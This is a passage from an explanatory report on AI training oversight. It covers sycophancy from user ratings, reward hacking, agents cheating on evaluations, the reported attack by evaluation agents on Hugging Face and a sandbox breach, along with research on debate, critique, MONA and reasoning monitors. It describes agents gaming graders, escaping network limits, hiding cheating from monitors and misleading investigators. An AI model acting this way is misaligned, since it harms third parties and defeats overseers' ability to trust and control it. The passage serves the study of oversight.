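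A new signal can do this even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58, but if they carry half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order switches when the ratings carry about 43 percent. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

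The ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI did not report training a version that differed only in the ratings. Its explanation is therefore an informed judgment by people who knew the run, without the kind of control that Shao and colleagues used to isolate the effect of a reward.

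The review before release also had weaknesses. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The results were favourable, but this trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so the same flattery was likely to score well in both.

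Only the expert testers, experienced staff who talk with each model at length before release, noticed anything. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release.

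People therefore provided both the misleading score and the warning. A user rating one reply mainly knows whether they liked it, while the testers knew what OpenAI wanted from the model and could compare its behaviour over many conversations. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the reward closer to the grounded rewards Silver and Sutton recommend, though a satisfied user can still be wrong about whether an answer helped.

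### Automatic rewards and tasks that cannot be done

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an attack its agents had carried out on another company in July. To explain the agents' behaviour, OpenAI's researchers had reviewed millions of attempts from training and testing. They describe several in which an automatic score rewarded cheating.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw in the environment that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted that code as its own. It received a positive reward because the scoring method could not detect that the code was copied.

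In another task, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular update time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the underlying machine, changed the time there, and again earned a positive reward. In May 2026, other agents received tasks that depended on files they could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but explained that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

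Impossible tasks are an extreme case of the problem with hard tasks described earlier, since every rewarded attempt is wrong. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts if all of them fail. If one attempt uses a forbidden method that the checker accepts, it receives an advantage of √15 (about +3.87), and each of the 15 honest failures receives −0.26. An impossible task may therefore do no harm for a long time and then begin to teach only cheating. OpenAI does not say which optimiser it used, but any method that favours higher-scoring attempts would also reinforce the cheating.

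OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the July attack. Most of it was simple, such as finding answers on public websites. More elaborate probing of the surrounding computer systems also increased during one of those runs. OpenAI notes that what counts as cheating is hard to define, because developers sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

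Some models also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, where the reward imitated human judgment, the models' errors became harder for people to spot. Both findings fit the idea that models learn to deceive whatever determines their score, but the models and tasks differed too much between the studies to confirm it.

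One would also expect cheating to increase over a run if the model simply became better at finding loopholes. To isolate the effect of rewarding cheating, OpenAI would have needed a second run without the faulty tasks, and it does not describe one.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) comes closer to such a test. The researchers told a pretrained model how to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt, then trained it on some of the coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, none of which the reward had ever favoured. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

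Ordinary safety training with human feedback hid part of the problem. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did safety training on a wider variety of situations. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, was to add an instruction during training that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that the other misbehaviour comes less from cheating itself than from learning to cheat while treating it as forbidden.

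These experiments used real environments, but the researchers taught the models how to cheat. The results show that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often this happens when models aren't taught to cheat.

### Cheating during evaluations

In a 2025 account of cheating on agent evaluations, NIST, the US government's standards institute, raises the possibility that a model that has learned shortcuts in training may also use them during evaluations. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid it and the model had no way to know. This definition identifies, without assigning blame, scores that no longer measure what the evaluator meant to measure. Such scores make a model that follows the spirit of the task look worse than one that does not.

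NIST collected several evaluators' examples of models cheating on benchmarks. The company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These examples don't prove that the models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, because the evaluators could not compare the models with versions trained differently.

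METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. It measures a model's time horizon on software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon, for example, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. It calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

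| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

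METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The cheating therefore made METR more dependent on OpenAI for its evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found the visible misconduct partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, and was willing to share what it found, it would probably also notice more serious tendencies. METR said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

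### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack took place during an evaluation, after the models' training. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them found ways to communicate and reach outside systems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

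Two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who made the "training game" argument described earlier. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

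The tasks contributed heavily. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had given the agents hard problems and a lot of time, but no acceptable way to report that a task could not be done.

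The instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. The instructions were less clear in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI, agents in that test had access to the open internet without explicit rules for using it, and the institute identified this as a possible cause of their unauthorised actions.

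Within hours, the agents on ExploitGym had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. Their main difficulty was that the benchmark's published paper, which they had read, describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check and would have accepted the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and that stealing solutions was a lesser motive.

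OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, though it also describes agents that already had the right answer and continued because of the imagined check. This work did not improve their scores. The difference between the two accounts matters for prevention. Hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them. Explaining the scoring clearly might have removed their reason to continue, but it would also have revealed that the shortcut worked.

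This was an evaluation, so no reward during the attack changed the models. But the research model had been trained when agents could already use an earlier message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had increased over one of the training runs. It thinks the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, because both questions were outside the agreed scope.

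In a later comparison, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. How often a model behaves a certain way in tests can therefore be a poor guide to how often customers would see that behaviour.

Staff had several chances to intervene before the attack, as OpenAI's two accounts show.

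| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software service, which had crashed the day before | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
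| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff began to stop the runs and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The last alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. People had seen the agents' behaviour in May and June, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Staff who understood it also needed to reach those who could stop the work.

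Another case became public only because people outside the company found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Nobody can use the cases that happen to become public to estimate how often training or testing goes wrong. A company that searches hard for failures and publishes what it finds will also appear worse than one that does neither.

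### The training run of 20 September

The next incident occurred during training, and the score was right. An agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and looked there for the answer. When that also failed, it found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

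Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". But as Byrnes warned, a penalty comes only after the agent has acted. The consequences were small in this case. After its first tests, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 containing clues from the task and four asking for other ways to reach the web. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones.

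The search tool and the network controls both failed, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused other work with its most capable models.

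### Whether a human scorer would have helped

The failures of automatic scoring do not show whether people should take over the scoring again, because nobody repeated the same runs with human scorers. In the GPT-4o update, human ratings were part of the problem. In the September run, a person could at best have given the same penalty as the automatic reward, and no earlier.

The copied software library is a better candidate. A person who saw only the finished code would probably have given it full marks, since it was identical to the original. Someone who read the agent's actions could have noticed where the code came from. But Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 records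 of that length.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The copies made mistakes that the investigators caught only later, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Once, an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository as a harmless one, and the copy summarising the episode did not make the deception clear. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

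## Experiments on checking work that people cannot fully judge

Wijk and colleagues' difficulty with the Hugging Face records also arises in training. A training run can produce far more attempts than people could read, and some work is too technical for the available people to judge, however much time they have.

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to extend limited human judgment, usually by having AI systems help the judge. To test a method, they need to know whether the judge was right, so they choose tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and use non-experts or a weaker model as the judge. The results may not apply to tasks without known answers, where people most need help.

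### Critiques written by models

Checking one alleged mistake is often easier than checking a whole piece of work. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, a person can run it on an empty list without understanding the rest of the code.

Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues did the same for program code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critiques helped people find flaws in both, but that the models also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, though their own work was harder to criticise.

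Elasky and colleagues tested critiques as a source of reward. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 percent of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70 percent but a macro-F1 of only 41 percent, because it never finds a wrong answer.

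| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (within chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (within chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
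| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. The experiments with faulty verifiers suggest that accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right from wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking when given a critic's claims and mostly summarised them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

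They also let the proposer and critic reply to each other, but removing the replies made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. They suggest that developers first test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. The test needs answers already known to be right or wrong, so people still have to verify a sample of each new kind of work.

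### Debate and recursive reward modelling

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. They hoped a false answer would be harder to defend, because the opponent can keep challenging its weakest claim until the dispute narrows to something the judge can check.

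DeepMind described recursive reward modelling in the same year. The textbook section *Learning from feedback* explains it as breaking a complex task into simpler ones and training a reward model at each level. To judge a long scientific report, for example, a person might use one assistant that checks calculations and another that compares claims with the cited papers. People would first have trained those assistants by judging calculations and comparisons, which are easier to judge than the report. People judge the simplest tasks directly and the harder ones with help from assistants, so an error they miss in the simplest tasks can affect every level above.

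Both proposals assume that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it. *Learning from feedback* compares this with tasting a dish, which takes no skill in cooking. But training a language model to do a task can make it worse at judging that task. When Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, its accuracy at judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8 to 55.2 percent. The assumption can also fail when the judge has to decide whether a final answer is right. Finding a faulty step does not settle this, since bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem again.

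### Debates before human and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments and recruited 507 non-experts, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The copies argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words.

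Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy condition, where a single adviser argued for one statement and the participant could ask questions, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a related finding that judges agree more often with stronger advisers and become less accurate as a result.

The 16-point rise overstates what people learned, because they started at 41 percent and would have reached about 50 by guessing at random between the two statements. After the debates, they were about eight points better than chance, so their judgments would still provide a very noisy reward.

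Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from the same judges. In a sample that pooled two of the debate conditions, counting only verdicts with a reported confidence of at least 85 percent raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but it discarded more than 70 percent of the verdicts. When several people's verdicts were combined, with more weight for the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

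Model judges gave mixed results. With no belief planted in its instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

Judges on panels of identical models tended to conform to the majority. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer in 26 percent of cases and a wrong one in 18 percent. In seven-judge panels of different models, minority judges gave up right answers in 11 percent of cases and wrong ones in 28 percent, so discussion favored correct answers. Increasing panel size from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. A developer who replaces human judges with many copies of one model may therefore get more agreement without more correct verdicts.

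### Training models by debate

The debaters in these trials had not learned to win debates. Training could make them more informative or more manipulative. To test which happens, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, as reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

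They compared this with training Alice on the judge's verdict alone. Her reward then kept rising, while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

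With Bob in the exchange, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. It peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the right answers determined the reward. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop training.

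Bob's critiques had a word limit. In early runs without one, his critiques grew long, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

Even with the limit, Bob was not an honest critic. The researchers' usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on defeating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but it brought no advantage with the stronger judge.

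In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend some of this behaviour. They say Bob can argue like a lawyer, and even lie, if this trains Alice to be right, because developers would release only Alice's first answer. But they admit that Bob's capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws do not inspire confidence. They also warn that the method depends on both sides trying to win, and two copies of an already untrustworthy model could cooperate to fool the judge.

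According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but their critic exploited the judge more and more. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve.

No person judged anything during this training. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's view, people write the rules of the debate, audit its results and revise the rules. An audit can use the answer key when the task is mathematics. But they intend the method for open-ended tasks, where someone would have to judge a sample of Alice's answers without a key. Their experiments did not test whether people can do that well.

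### Weak-to-strong training

Another approach is to leave the judge's errors uncorrected and test whether a stronger model can still learn the right behaviour. In the weak-to-strong design, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a weak model stands in for human supervisors and labels a set of examples, making some mistakes. Researchers train a stronger model on those labels, then compare it with the same strong model trained on correct labels.

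The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model is right 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75 percent after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75 percent.

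A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. As with verifiers, scattered mistakes in the labels do less harm than repeated ones, which the student can learn as if they were part of the task.

Percentages of the gap recovered are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same starting point, and researchers do not always start from the weak model. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 percent of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6). Their starting point, 72.6 percent, was Alice's best accuracy when trained on the judge's verdict alone. The judge itself solved 66.7 percent of the same problems. Measured from there, debate would have recovered 76 percent of the gap, and training without Bob would have recovered 56 percent.

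By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to look for better training methods of this kind. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and refined the results. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem. However, their target was a measure of how much of the gap the training recovered, and calculating it requires correct labels. Nobody can supply those labels when a model's work is beyond every available expert.

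### When the gap in ability widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and gave models Elo ratings in each role, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

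An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent of the time, and one rated 800 points lower wins 1 percent.

Skill in a particular game does not rise at the same rate as general ability, which the researchers measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. When the task was to hide malicious behaviour in a program, attacking skill rose much more with general ability than inspecting skill did, mainly because more of the stronger models' hidden attacks worked. The attacks that worked were no harder to detect.

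Engels and colleagues then calculated how well oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, both succeed only 64 percent of the time. The table shows their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

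| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger opponents. Debate has the highest rate by a wide margin, but a judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time. The other games are crude stand-ins for real oversight. In the wargame, for example, both sides write lists of actions and a third model narrates what happens. The exact percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The more useful finding is that the tasks differ in whether extra ability helps the overseer or the opponent, and developers can measure this before they rely on a method.

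### Scoring steps by how promising they look

All these methods try to help a judge recognise bad work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead limits what a model can learn from training, so that the model has no incentive to develop plans its overseers do not understand. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action to maximise

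reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training strengthens that early action, even if nobody would have approved of it. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

reward now + the overseer's approval of this action.

The overseer can predict the action's long-term effects when deciding whether it is a good idea, but must base the approval on that prediction and not on what the action led to.

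Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a two-step task, using a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose the program has to decide whether a number is even. If the model tests only 2, 4 and 6, a program that always answers "yes" passes. Each test is correct, so the tests would be approved if they were checked only for correctness.

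An invented example shows why the two methods lead to different tests. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 when the model writes them, and the later program then earns 0.5 on average. Easy tests earn 0.8, and the later program then earns 1. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests, by 1.8 to 1.4. MONA counts only the reward for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones, by 0.9 to 0.8.

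In the experiment, the model given ordinary training earned high measured rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards but wrote programs that worked much better. In a second experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. The agent learned to pass the nationality to itself in a hidden code under ordinary training, but not under MONA. In a third experiment, on a simple grid, an agent could block the camera recording its score, and it learned to do so only under ordinary training.

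MONA reduces performance whenever the best plan is one the overseer would not have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would give an agent little incentive to learn such a move. In Silver and Sutton's terms, human prejudgement puts a ceiling on the agent's performance, but in return people can follow its plans. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they consider the present risks too limited to justify the lost performance.

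MONA also does not prevent an agent from gaming its reward with a single action. A flattering answer that wins immediate approval still earns a reward, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current step. MONA depends more on human foresight than the other methods in this section do, although developers can train a reward model or another AI system to supply the approval.

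### Reading a model's reasoning

The loan experiment also illustrates a danger in supervising a model's written reasoning. Reading it can reveal intentions that are hidden in the finished work. But if the reward depends on what the reasoning reveals, a model can get a higher reward by changing how it writes its reasoning while continuing the same behaviour.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks. A weaker model could detect much of the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning, and it did better than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on reasoning, even if that means giving up some performance.

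One precaution is to hide a model's reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. Kenton and colleagues did this in their debate experiment, where the judge and the opposing debater saw only the final response. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct reward for making it look good, but training still affects it, because an update that makes certain answers more likely also changes the parameters that produce the reasoning.

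For this kind of monitoring to work, people have to choose what counts as a warning sign and keep the warnings out of the reward, even when a penalty would make the visible problem disappear. It also works only while models write down what they intend. In August 2026, Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tended to appear in its reasoning, but cautioned that this might not be true of later models.

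### Automating the overseers

Anthropic made that observation about a project in which models did the safety research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human involvement. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the idea to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

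For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code for violations.

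The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

They then took the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 80, 50 and 20 percent give 43 percent, but a single share of zero makes the mean zero, so a method had to improve results on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

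The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also mostly did better than the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit in which a model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Improvements from training against only one test did not carry over in this way, so the choice of several different tests contributed to the success.

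For comparison, 28people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the people closed 20 percent. The agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the human figure is an average of all six proposals. The best human proposal did much better than that average, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at 20 percent.

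The people also had only one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. The scoring increased the effect of this difference, because an idea that failed to improve one of the four tests received no credit, and the person who proposed it could not revise it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest. In a fairer test of human guidance, they started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

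The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, which had been an independent check in the main experiments. The result is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one on a chosen measure, but much weaker evidence that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

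A monitor searched the agents' records, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and the monitor was also Opus 4.8.

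Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the repairs survive later reinforcement learning, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. Most importantly, every failure they studied already had public tests, so people had noticed the problem, described it and found a way to measure it before the agents began. They propose keeping that division of labour, with people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

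Much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on work of this kind, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking it would notice, even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then believe that they had succeeded and might release the next model on that basis, whereas they would know they had failed if they had simply found no solution.

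## Oversight of reward sources, tasks and whole training runs

People who no longer judge individual attempts can still check the evaluator that scores those attempts, the supply of tasks and environments, and the training run as a whole. One such check can affect many attempts. For example, if an engineer notices that a test suite doesn't include an empty input and adds that case, every later attempt at the task gets a more accurate reward.

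### Three things to evaluate

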